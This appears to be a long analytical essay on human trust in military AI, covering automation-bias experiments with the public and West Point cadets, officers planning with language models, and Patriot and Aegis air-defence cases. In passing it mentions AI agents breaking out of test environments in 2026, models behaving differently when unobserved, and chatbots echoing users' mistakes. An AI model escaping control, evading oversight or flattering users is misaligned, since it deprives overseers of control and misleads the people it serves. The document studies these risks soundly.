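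Research on the Dunning–Kruger effect describes beginners becoming overconfident once they have learned the basics of a subject. If the same happens with military AI, a short briefing could do harm. A colonel who ignored a targeting tool because she didn't understand it might leave a half-day course trusting it too much, and need much more training before her judgement improved.

Horowitz and Kahn combined measures of people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a score from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions tested knowledge. Familiarity meant how much people had heard, read or studied about AI. Experience covered programming and the use of products such as translation apps, including whether people realised that these contained AI.

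### Friend or enemy?

To test the curve, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only adults in cities.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, in which they learned immediately whether they were right. In the ten harder rounds that followed, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some of the features were partly or completely hidden.

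After respondents gave their first answer in each round, a supposed team member usually offered advice. A computer program randomly chose whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. Respondents could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood.

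The main measure was switching, meaning that the final answer differed from the first. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that researchers often measure reliance by the share of answers people change to match advice. It also notes that appropriate reliance means both accepting helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice. A switching rate doesn't separate the two, so a high rate could reflect either good judgement or gullibility.

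Respondents switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn estimated from a statistical model that, when the adviser was an AI, people with the lowest background score had a 20 per cent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest. The rise was steepest for familiarity alone, where the chance went from 19 to 29 per cent and then fell to 22 per cent.

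The fall in switching among the best-informed respondents is less certain than it looks. In the model, the log-odds of switching (a rescaled probability) change with background, *B*, by 1.289*B* − 1.547*B*². The predicted switching rate falls to 16 per cent only at a perfect score of 1. The highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the rate is about 19 per cent, so the best-informed respondents would have switched about as often as the least informed. The formula peaks at a score of about 0.42, and three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so for most of them more background went with more switching. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions correctly, so the experiment can't show much about real experts.

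The quality of the switches is better evidence for the hypothesis. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly in practice rounds and counted how often switching to match an AI's advice corrected a mistake rather than creating one. That share rose with AI background from about 50 per cent, roughly what guessing would produce, to nearly 70 per cent. Within this group, people with more background seem to have been better at choosing when to follow the advice.

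Respondents' confidence in themselves also affected how often they switched their answers after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. The description of the adviser's testing had little effect on people who distrusted AI in general, but people with above-average trust were more willing to follow an algorithm described as fully tested.

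### The same test at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

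There were reasons to expect either result. Officers under pressure to act fast might hand too much to a machine, especially if they didn't understand its technical limits. But West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and they have a strong incentive to learn, since they may soon depend on such systems in combat.

The cadets scored higher on every measure of AI background. In the lower half of this table, "net agreement" is the percentage who agreed with a statement minus the percentage who disagreed.

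| Measure | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| AI background (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| AI knowledge | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| AI familiarity | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| AI experience | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Overall trust in AI | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Net agreement that AI has many beneficial uses | +87.7 | +72.5 |
| Net agreement that AI is exciting | +79.5 | +61.6 |
| Net agreement that AI is dangerous | +36.2 | +16.2 |
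| Net agreement that AI is sinister | −32.8 | +6.9 |
| Net agreement that AI is more accurate than humans | −6.9 | +26.6 |

The cadets were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers, so familiarity evidently had not just reassured them. These attitudes are compatible, but they nearly cancel out in the overall trust score. A survey that reported only that score would have missed the most interesting difference between the groups.

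Defense One's article *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) misread these net scores as ordinary percentages and claimed that about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about AI's dangers. Net scores can't show that. The cadets' +36 could mean that 60 per cent agreed and 24 per cent disagreed, and the civilians' +16 could mean 50 and 34 per cent. The share of cadets who worried would then be only a fifth larger than the share of civilians.

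The knowledge score is also narrow, and does not measure whether cadets know how an AI system might fail in the field. It is based on two questions. In one, respondents had to pick out true statements, such as that machine learning is a type of AI. In the other, they had to identify the types of AI, and the correct answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. Only 33 cadets (14 per cent) got both right.

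Cadets switched their answers a little more than half as often as the public in both sets of rates that Kahn and colleagues published. In their tables, cadets switched in 0.14 of all rounds with advice, human or AI, and the public in 0.23. In the text and a chart of average switching by type of advice, the rates are 0.065 and 0.116, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The public's charted rates for AI advice (0.121) and human advice (0.111) add up to about 0.23, so the researchers may have divided the switches for each type by all rounds with advice, though the cadets' two rates add up to slightly less than 0.14.

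The description of the adviser's testing affected the cadets, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference. On the charted measure, cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when the adviser had finished its testing and 0.046 when it had not. The description barely affected the public, whose rates were 0.117 and 0.114.

Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of calibrated trust, and paying attention to testing is a sensible habit. In the experiment, however, the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, and cadets saw no test results, so they had to take the description on trust. Officers with this habit will judge well if the testers are honest and know what to look for, but will trust the system more than they should if the testers have missed a type of failure.

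### One aircraft, four outcomes

To see what counts as good judgement here, suppose the aircraft on the screen is an enemy. A cadet gives her first answer, and then an AI gives its advice. If they disagree, there are four possible outcomes.

| Cadet's first answer | AI's advice | Cadet's final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Enemy | Correct use |
| Friendly (wrong) | Enemy (right) | Friendly | Algorithm aversion |
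| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Enemy | Correct rejection |
| Enemy (right) | Friendly (wrong) | Friendly | Automation bias |

In the second and fourth rows, the cadet lets an enemy aircraft through. If the aircraft were friendly, the same two mistakes would lead her to fire on her own side. Similar mistakes have killed people in incidents involving the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

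Kahn and colleagues counted these outcomes in the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets showed automation bias in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9 per cent). Algorithm aversion was almost the same in both groups, at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. The researchers concluded that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice.

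That conclusion is doubtful, because the aversion figures probably include many cases in which cadets rejected nothing. The researchers wrote that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer. But their count of 516 is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is about 519). The advice would have been right in roughly 258 of those rounds, so 229 cases of aversion would mean that cadets rejected good advice 89 per cent of the time. That is hard to believe, given that they identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. It is more likely that many cadets had the right answer from the start, agreed with the AI, and were counted as rejecting its advice because they did not switch. The figures therefore don't show how often cadets rejected good advice.

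The regression is a better test of automation bias because it uses only rounds in which the AI was wrong. Kahn and colleagues analysed 870 such rounds, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background. The predicted rate of automation bias was 8.3 per cent for cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15 to 21.3). The West Point coefficient of −0.937 means that a cadet's odds of following the bad advice were about 60 per cent lower than those of a member of the public.

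Real operators may do worse than either group. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, but an army would field only a much more accurate one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Years of experience with a very good system might therefore make an officer less alert. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which an operator does nothing because the machine raised no alarm.

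### Was it the training?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training made the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it. In their regression, after adjustments, people with higher AI background scores were no less likely to follow wrong advice, and the gap between cadets and the public remained. The researchers tested only a straight-line relationship, so they could have missed a curved one. Even so, the results give some reason to doubt that AI knowledge, at least as the background score measures it, explains the gap.

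The difference between the cadets and the public could be due to timing, because the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many young people had used chatbots and caught them making things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on technological knowledge, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair for the aircraft task but doesn't apply to the questions about attitudes. Cadets may have called AI dangerous more often because people in general had heard more about its dangers by 2025.

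Selection could also explain the result. West Point selects its students, who have themselves chosen a military career, and only the 45 per cent who volunteered answered the survey. The comparison group came from nine countries, and the regression did not adjust for nationality.

The practice scores suggest another explanation. With nothing hidden and no time limit, the comparison group identified only 52 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Many of them must have misunderstood the task or not been trying. People who click carelessly will change their answers more often, whatever they think of AI. For example, if a quarter of the group clicked at random, switching half the time, and the rest behaved exactly like cadets, the group would switch in 23 per cent of rounds, which is the rate in the tables. But the same assumption would explain less than half of the gap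 in automation bias, and that gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so carelessness is probably only part of the explanation.

West Point could settle much of this quite cheaply by randomly assigning cadets to take an AI course in the autumn or the spring, then testing them all at Christmas. A new survey of young Americans in the same month would avoid comparing results from different years.

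Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defence, told Defense One that the result suggested training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". He also said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The article's headline made a stronger claim, that West Pointers "can be trained" to judge AI better.

### Experiments that did train people

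A few recent experiments with civilians did provide training. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), researchers recruited 313 American adults online and had some of them play a language model going through training. This group averaged 55.2 points on an AI literacy questionnaire, compared with 51.4 for a control group. The improvement was in how participants rated their own understanding. According to the experience curve, confidence is least reliable in people who have just learned a little, so the higher self-ratings could reflect better understanding or overconfidence.

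*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing judgement. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did this before and after a lesson on writing prompts, which for some focused on AI's tendency to agree with its user. Those who started with poor rankings got poorer advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes. After the lessons, it repeated fewer mistakes, though the problem did not disappear.

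The aircraft experiments could not detect this kind of error, because their advice did not depend on what the respondent had said. If an officer asks a chatbot to check her plan, it may repeat her mistake in better prose, and she may take that as a second opinion. To guard against this, she needs to know that chatbots can behave this way, which the quiz at West Point did not cover.

Changing what the AI shows its user may help as much as training. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four ways of presenting an AI's answers to questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI alone got 60 per cent right. People who saw only its answers got 48.5 per cent, and those who also saw its stated probabilities got 47 per cent. Explanations written by experts raised the score to 55.5 per cent, and explanations written by a language model raised it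 to 72.5 per cent. Even this last group corrected only 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors. The other three groups would have scored higher by accepting every answer the AI gave.

### Officers with language models

Recent evidence on serving officers comes mostly from staff-college exercises in which nobody assigned training at random. The exercises are still useful because the officers planned operations, which is closer to their real work than identifying aircraft.

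In July 2025 a team on a staff course at the US Army War College had access to Donovan, a military AI tool, during a war game about the Pacific. The game's organisers had discouraged the team from using the tool at the outset because of problems in earlier games. One of those games, a week-long exercise in May, showed that Donovan could not calculate or reason about geography as well as planners need, according to the U.S. Army War College's *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*.

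*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the July team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players built their thinking around it. They noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." They nearly lost the game because of the delay. The organisers' caution was evidently not enough to stop the players from trusting a fluent answer.

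Two weeks earlier, Army strategists on another course had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyber attack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than the AI's first suggestion, so they were able to overrule it. But none of them considered Taiwan, and the AI's output didn't mention it either. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to the technology's inability to reason about anything new, but a single omission that the humans also made is weak evidence for that. They describe their own evidence as anecdotal. They sensibly advise planners to try to break a model during their own training before using it in operations, which teaches them where that particular tool fails.

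Officers studying at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College knew that language models make things up, and this affected when they used one. During the 2024–25 academic year, the college gave a few students a model for four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students used it more often when working outside their own speciality. One artillery officer was much keener to use it for planning supplies, because he expected it to be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the finer points of his own.

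His reasoning about the model was probably right, but it led him to rely on AI where he was least able to spot a mistake. A supply officer might have noticed at once that a fuel estimate was too low. So knowing about AI is only part of good judgement, and knowing the subject may matter more. Chapa and Cantu also found that students who had little practice with the tool went from enthusiastic to frustrated. Those who persisted said they got better answers, though they may have been better users from the start.

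Training officers only to be suspicious would be a mistake. Breaking Defense (2026) reported on an Air Force experiment in which the best of several AI tools produced tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. A planner who refused such help on principle would have done worse. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, describes an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which two students with AI agents finished an analysis in two hours, while 14 classmates took about five. The AI version lacked maps, and it left out risk assessments because the students' instructions had not covered them properly. The exercise measured speed and output, so it does not show whether the two students would have caught a serious error.

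### Senior officials and AGI

Good judgement is easier to learn in the aircraft task because the guide gives three things to look for, the practice rounds reveal mistakes at once, and every aircraft has a correct label. An official who expects AGI in 2032 has no such guide or practice rounds, and she may have to decide on budgets and treaties years before she learns whether her forecast was right.

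Campaign planning is somewhere in between. In War on the Rocks, a planner at U.S. Forces Japan describes how he and his colleagues used language models every day to work on real plans. The models made it much easier to produce a coherent plan, but they could not settle which of several competing goals should come first. A plan can be coherent and still put the wrong goal first, and the planners may not find out unless there is a war. People can therefore use AI every day in this kind of work and get very little feedback on whether they were right to trust it.

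Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people followed a machine's advice, not what they believed about the technology's future. The experience curve may therefore not apply to how ministers and generals judge advanced AI, though those who have had one briefing may be at its over-confident peak. An official could trust a chatbot too much and still be too dismissive of AGI, and knowledge that helps with one judgement would not necessarily help with the other. For example, someone who can name the three types of machine learning has no special insight into whether an AI agent will behave differently when nobody is watching.

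The cadets' combination of attitudes might carry over to officials. An official who finds AI both useful and dangerous is more likely to ask for limits and tests than one who finds it only useful or only dangerous, though no study has checked this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared the decisions of 107 national security experts with those of players simulated by language models in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China. It does not show how experts respond to a model's advice. Researchers could test this idea by running a similar game in which a model advises the players, and varying at random how much they learn about its flaws beforehand.

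Nobody can practise predicting the arrival of AGI, but officials could also create some of the missing feedback by forecasting nearer events, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test by the spring or leave its assigned network during a trial. After a few dozen forecasts, an official who had given 90 per cent to things that happened half the time would know that she was over-confident. That would not prove her estimate for 2032 wrong, but it would give her good reason to be less sure of it.

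## How does organisational culture shape what counts as a risk?

For decades, the US Army and US Navy have operated air-defence systems that can track and shoot down targets without human help. The systems are similar, but the services taught their crews to treat them in nearly opposite ways. An officer's view of a machine therefore depends partly on which service she is in and partly on what she knows about AI. It is much harder to show that such habits cause accidents, because the services also differ in missions, equipment and suppliers.

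"Organisational culture" is a more useful term when it refers to things an outsider could check: what the organisation rewards, who may object, how people report errors, and what everyone assumes without argument. Otherwise it can easily become a label for anything unexplained. They could ask, for example, whether a manager who delays a system to fix a fault still gets promoted, whether a sergeant can halt a system without asking a colonel, and what happens to a crew that reports a near miss. Assumptions are harder to observe, but manuals and default settings often reveal them.

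Voss and Ryseff (2022), in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*, analysed the wording of official documents. They found that the Pentagon was much more hierarchical than software companies. The two differed most in their sense of duty and least in their emphasis on belonging to a group. Such documents mostly show what leaders want the culture to be. Leaders can praise candour in a strategy document even if a captain who reports a fault still damages her career.

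### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares Patriot, the Army's land-based air-defence system, with Aegis, the Navy's system for warships. Operators of either system can identify each radar track by hand, have the machine identify it, have the machine pick out threats for them to engage, or let it fire by itself unless they stop it. The Army and the Navy chose different settings.

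| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Guidance from 2002 told crews to fight in the automatic engagement mode | Doctrine favoured decisions by people |
| Training | "Rote drills", according to critics, with little exercise of judgement | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction |
| Crew | Operators who learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors who could identify a track by hand even in an automatic mode |

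The Army had a good reason for its default, because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Kahn and colleagues add that Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. But *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, recounts how a timing error during that war stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia.

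The danger that Patriot missile batteries posed to friendly aircraft became obvious during the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a missile that destroyed the battery but hurt no one. About a week later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. These three incidents were a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

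The crews also faced a very different mix of aircraft and missiles from the one the Army had prepared them for. According to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*, the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. To illustrate, if every sortie had passed one battery and the system had mistaken one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong. In a war with many missiles and few friendly aircraft, the same software would rarely raise a false alarm, and a habit of trusting it would do little harm.

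In some of the incidents, Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a track that the system had misidentified. Breaking Defense reports that the F/A-18 was lost after the Army had introduced new measures to put humans firmly in control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. Teaching a crew when to reject a target takes much longer than changing a setting, which commanders can do in a day.

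### Did the Vincennes crew reject the machine?

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

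In the later West Point study, Kahn and colleagues treat this as an example of harm caused by algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct output and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The CSET study presents it as a failure to trust the system under extreme stress. The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier, and intelligence had warned of an Iranian assault that weekend. Official investigators used the term "scenario fulfilment" for the tendency of highly trained people to ignore evidence that does not fit the event they expect.

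*Machine Failing* is more critical of the equipment. The Aegis display showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so controllers had to compare readings taken at different times and calculate the change during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s.

Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, then assigned the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who asked about the old number received accurate information about the Navy aircraft, which was descending. Their mistake would then have come from trusting the computer, not from algorithm aversion. The evidence for the number swap is incomplete, but the possibility makes the case too uncertain to use as a simple warning against distrusting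 computers.

The Navy's inquiry is better evidence of Navy culture. Its 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the manufacturer. Any account of what the ship did would mention its captain often, but the omission of RCA suggests that investigators were looking for errors among the people on board.

### What the comparison proves

The comparison between Patriot and Aegis shows that technology alone does not determine how much authority people give it. The Army and the Navy had similar machines and made different choices, each with its own dangers. But the comparison covers only two systems and lacks figures for how many hours each one operated safely, so it can't show whether the Army's approach or the Navy's is safer, or whether culture caused any particular death.

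Another problem is that the Navy manual Kahn and colleagues quote appeared in 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster. It may partly reflect what the Navy learned from that disaster, so it is weak evidence of what the crew had been taught by 1988. The Army guidance does not have this problem, because it came out a year before the shootings it is used to help explain.

The manual also shows that the Navy's distrust of machines did not necessarily make crews slow to fire. It told sailors to get as many aircraft as possible to check a contact that failed to identify itself, but if time was short, they had to "assume that the contact is an enemy". That assumption matters more to an airliner's safety than the crew's attitude to computers.

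According to *Machine Failing*, the main problem in both cases was how the Pentagon bought software. Contractors designed the systems in a fixed sequence and heard from operators only near the end, when changes were expensive. The paper cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field.

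That is a good argument against blaming operators, but it does not rule out culture as a cause, because purchasing offices have cultures too. Patriot had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Before the deaths at Dhahran, specialists knew about the timing error and had written a software patch, but they gave it low priority because they assumed that crews would not run the computer for long periods without restarting it. *Machine Failing* contends that a better Army culture could not have prevented those deaths. That seems doubtful, since engineers who routinely asked crews how they used the equipment might well have corrected the assumption.

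### Why ground troops preferred a pilot overhead

People in the same armed forces can also disagree about what makes a system risky. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 American troops who helped direct air strikes from the ground. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone. Some wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", someone who shared their danger.

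In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguished confidence (the belief that a drone can do the job) from trust (the willingness to use one). They expected experience to increase trust, but troops who had directed armed drones in combat were no more likely to prefer them. Those who had worked with drones unusually often leaned towards them slightly more, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

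Several drone pilots objected strongly. Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, pointed to what troops had done in combat. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, over 70 per cent of Reaper drone strikes were close enough to friendly forces to endanger them, and some were within 25 metres. Reapers are better than most fighters for these close strikes because their missiles have small warheads. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, had already disputed the idea that troops choose aircraft for the "warm fuzzy" feeling of having a pilot overhead.

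The combat record shows that many troops were willing to use drones when their lives were at stake, which is stronger evidence of willingness than a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence of preference, since a unit that needs a small explosion may choose a Reaper and still wish for a pilot overhead. The pilots had a professional interest in defending their aircraft, but that does not affect their criticism of the sample. Macdonald and Schneider included observers who were not qualified to direct strikes and asked respondents to suggest others, which can fill a sample with like-minded friends. The data were also three years old by 2018. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

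A human flies the Reaper by remote control, so the survey does not measure trust in AI. At most, it suggests that some troops see the pilot's distance from danger as a risk in itself. An accuracy test would not detect that concern, and drone crews may not share it, because they know how closely they follow a battle.

### What software engineers would accept

*Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of software engineers about military uses of AI. The respondents all worked in the private sector and were drawn from technology companies, defence contractors and graduates of leading computer science departments. Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, reported the result as good news for the Pentagon, but the survey cannot show how far apart the two sides are because it covered only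 one of them.

Most of the engineers were comfortable with a wide range of military AI, including software that manages supplies or helps after natural disasters. But 71 per cent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force without supervision, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*. Many of the officers and soldiers in the American, Australian and Finnish studies also objected to such weapons, so the two groups may set similar limits on military AI. The percentages can't be compared because the survey questions were too different.

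RAND's survey received 1,178 replies, a response rate of 1.1 per cent. An earlier CSET survey of AI professionals, in 2019, had only 164 respondents. Of these, 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 per cent felt neutral. Both surveys are now mainly of historical interest, because engineers answered them before ChatGPT was released and years before the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons.

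### Two theories of accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually cause serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they happen often. He thought no organisation could fully provide both the firm central control that tight coupling requires and the freedom that people on the spot need to handle complexity.

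The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this argument to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a worrying number of near misses. In 1979, for example, missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. *Machine Failing* attributes the false alarm to training data that someone had loaded at the same time as a brief circuit failure. Sagan also argued that officials have reasons to play down such incidents to protect their careers and budgets, which makes it harder for an organisation to learn from them.

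High-reliability researchers were impressed by organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents. In a 1987 article on American aircraft carriers, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight decks where even the most junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop operations. These researchers credit such safety records to respect for expertise, constant training and a willingness to learn from mistakes. They also found that when conditions changed, authority could move from senior officers to the people closest to a problem, which Perrow thought organisations would struggle to do.

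Applied to military AI, the theories lead to different predictions. *Machine Failing* adds a third, based on how militaries develop software.

| | Normal accidents | High reliability | Software development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Interactions nobody foresaw | Poor training and failure to learn from mistakes | Known or predictable faults that designers left in place |
| Prediction for military AI | Well-run units will have accidents too, especially with fast, connected systems | Some units will have far fewer accidents than others with the same system | Investigators will often find that users could have warned of the fault |
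| Remedy | Slow systems down, separate them or do without them | Train crews, encourage reports and let juniors call a halt | Involve operators from the first design |

Perrow's theory also gives a reason to be wary of extra safeguards. For example, a navy might install a second AI to check the first one's targets. If both were trained on similar data, they might make the same mistake, and the crew would take their agreement as confirmation. The second system would also add new connections that could fail.

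The high-reliability school offers more hope, but much of its evidence comes from operations where safety did not have to compete with fighting an enemy. Carrier crews also become reliable by repeating similar tasks for years, but under the January 2026 strategy, military users might get a new model within a month of its release, so their experience with the old one could quickly become misleading. An organisation also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, so this kind of learning would offer little protection if the first mistake were a permanent loss of control.

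Defence ministries could test the theories by giving many units the same AI system and comparing how many near misses each unit reports. They would need to interpret the counts carefully, because a unit with 20 reports might be more dangerous than one with two, or its members might be less afraid to report.

### Does defence thinking lower the standard for AI?

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that people are using talk of an AI arms race to weaken safety standards in defence. It mainly blames AI companies and organisations concerned with "AI safety", and treats traditional military safety engineering as the standard worth keeping.

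Khlaaf and West start with the idea of a risk threshold, the level of danger above which somebody must act. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project, suggested that nuclear power should not expose the public to a risk of more than about one death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy engineers should measure risks and public institutions should decide which were acceptable. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies now both measure the risks and decide which are acceptable. They add that companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and weakened their meanings. A safety case used to mean a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A general who hears that a chatbot has passed a safety evaluation might therefore imagine that it went through something like the checks on a nuclear reactor.

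Starr believed that armed forces and autocracies focus too much on the total harm to a group and too little on the harm to each individual. If only the total counts, disabling one person for a year is no worse than disabling 365 people for a day, though most people would think the one person suffers a much worse harm than each of the 365. One officer in Lushenko's war-college experiment reasoned from totals, weighing civilian deaths against soldiers saved, though across all participants civilian deaths affected trust more than soldiers saved did.

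Khlaaf and West accept that militaries have long experience of making dangerous machines safe, and they want officials to apply standards such as the Pentagon's MIL-STD-882 to AI. Under that standard, engineers are to eliminate hazards where they can and reduce the rest. But the history of Aegis suggests that having a standard is not enough. Three weeks after the Vincennes disaster, Congress's audit office reported that test crews had been able to work out the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks in advance. The Pentagon's software standard had also restricted how far designers and users could work together.

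Safety engineering is hardest to apply to general-purpose models. An engineer can list the hazards of a missile launcher because she knows what it is for, but the same language model might summarise emails in one office and suggest targets in another. Khlaaf and West would presumably conclude that nobody should use such a model for targeting until its makers can state precisely what it will do and prove it. Their position is coherent, and they believe it would help the United States, since unreliable AI gives enemies more weaknesses to exploit. But an official who thinks China will gain an advantage in the meantime will see a serious drawback to waiting.

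Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they call catastrophic risk "speculative". They wrote before AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, which made that word harder to defend for loss of control, though not for human extinction. They also present "AI safety" supporters as pushing for faster military adoption. Some are, but the Future of Life Institute, which funded the IST survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

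Used alone, Starr's threshold would not settle the matter either, because it would allow a risk that many of IST's respondents would not accept. A 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 2050 amounts to 500,000 expected deaths, or about 21,000 a year. That is fewer than three a year for every million people in the world, while Starr's threshold would allow 100. Starr noted that democracies consider the danger of mass deaths as well as the danger to each individual, and any threshold for advanced AI would have to do the same.

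### Competition, money and orders

Military culture may lead an officer to hurry an AI system into service, but other causes, such as competition between states, could produce the same behaviour. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and any service that expected fast missiles would be tempted to automate, whatever its traditions.

Money also affects how defence organisations respond to risk, because officials who believe a system is unsafe may lack the funds to replace it. Hawley recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much on it. *Machine Failing* reports that large contractors also resist newer methods of writing software because they might lose business to competitors.

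Political direction can change much faster than culture. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* warned that President Trump might weaken President Biden's rules on AI risk, which it already considered inadequate. In January 2026, Hegseth listed testing among the possible obstacles to adoption. An officer who shortens a test after that may be doing what she was told, and her private view of the risk may not have changed since 2024.

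The timing of changes can help separate these causes. If all the services cut back on testing within months of the January order, political direction is the most likely explanation, because habits rarely change that fast. If the Army and the Navy respond differently to the same order, their cultures may be the reason, provided they have similar systems, budgets and enemies. A fair comparison would follow one commercial model that both services use for the same office task, and record how often staff report its mistakes and what happens to those who report them.

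## Who staffs military AI programmes, and what training do they get?

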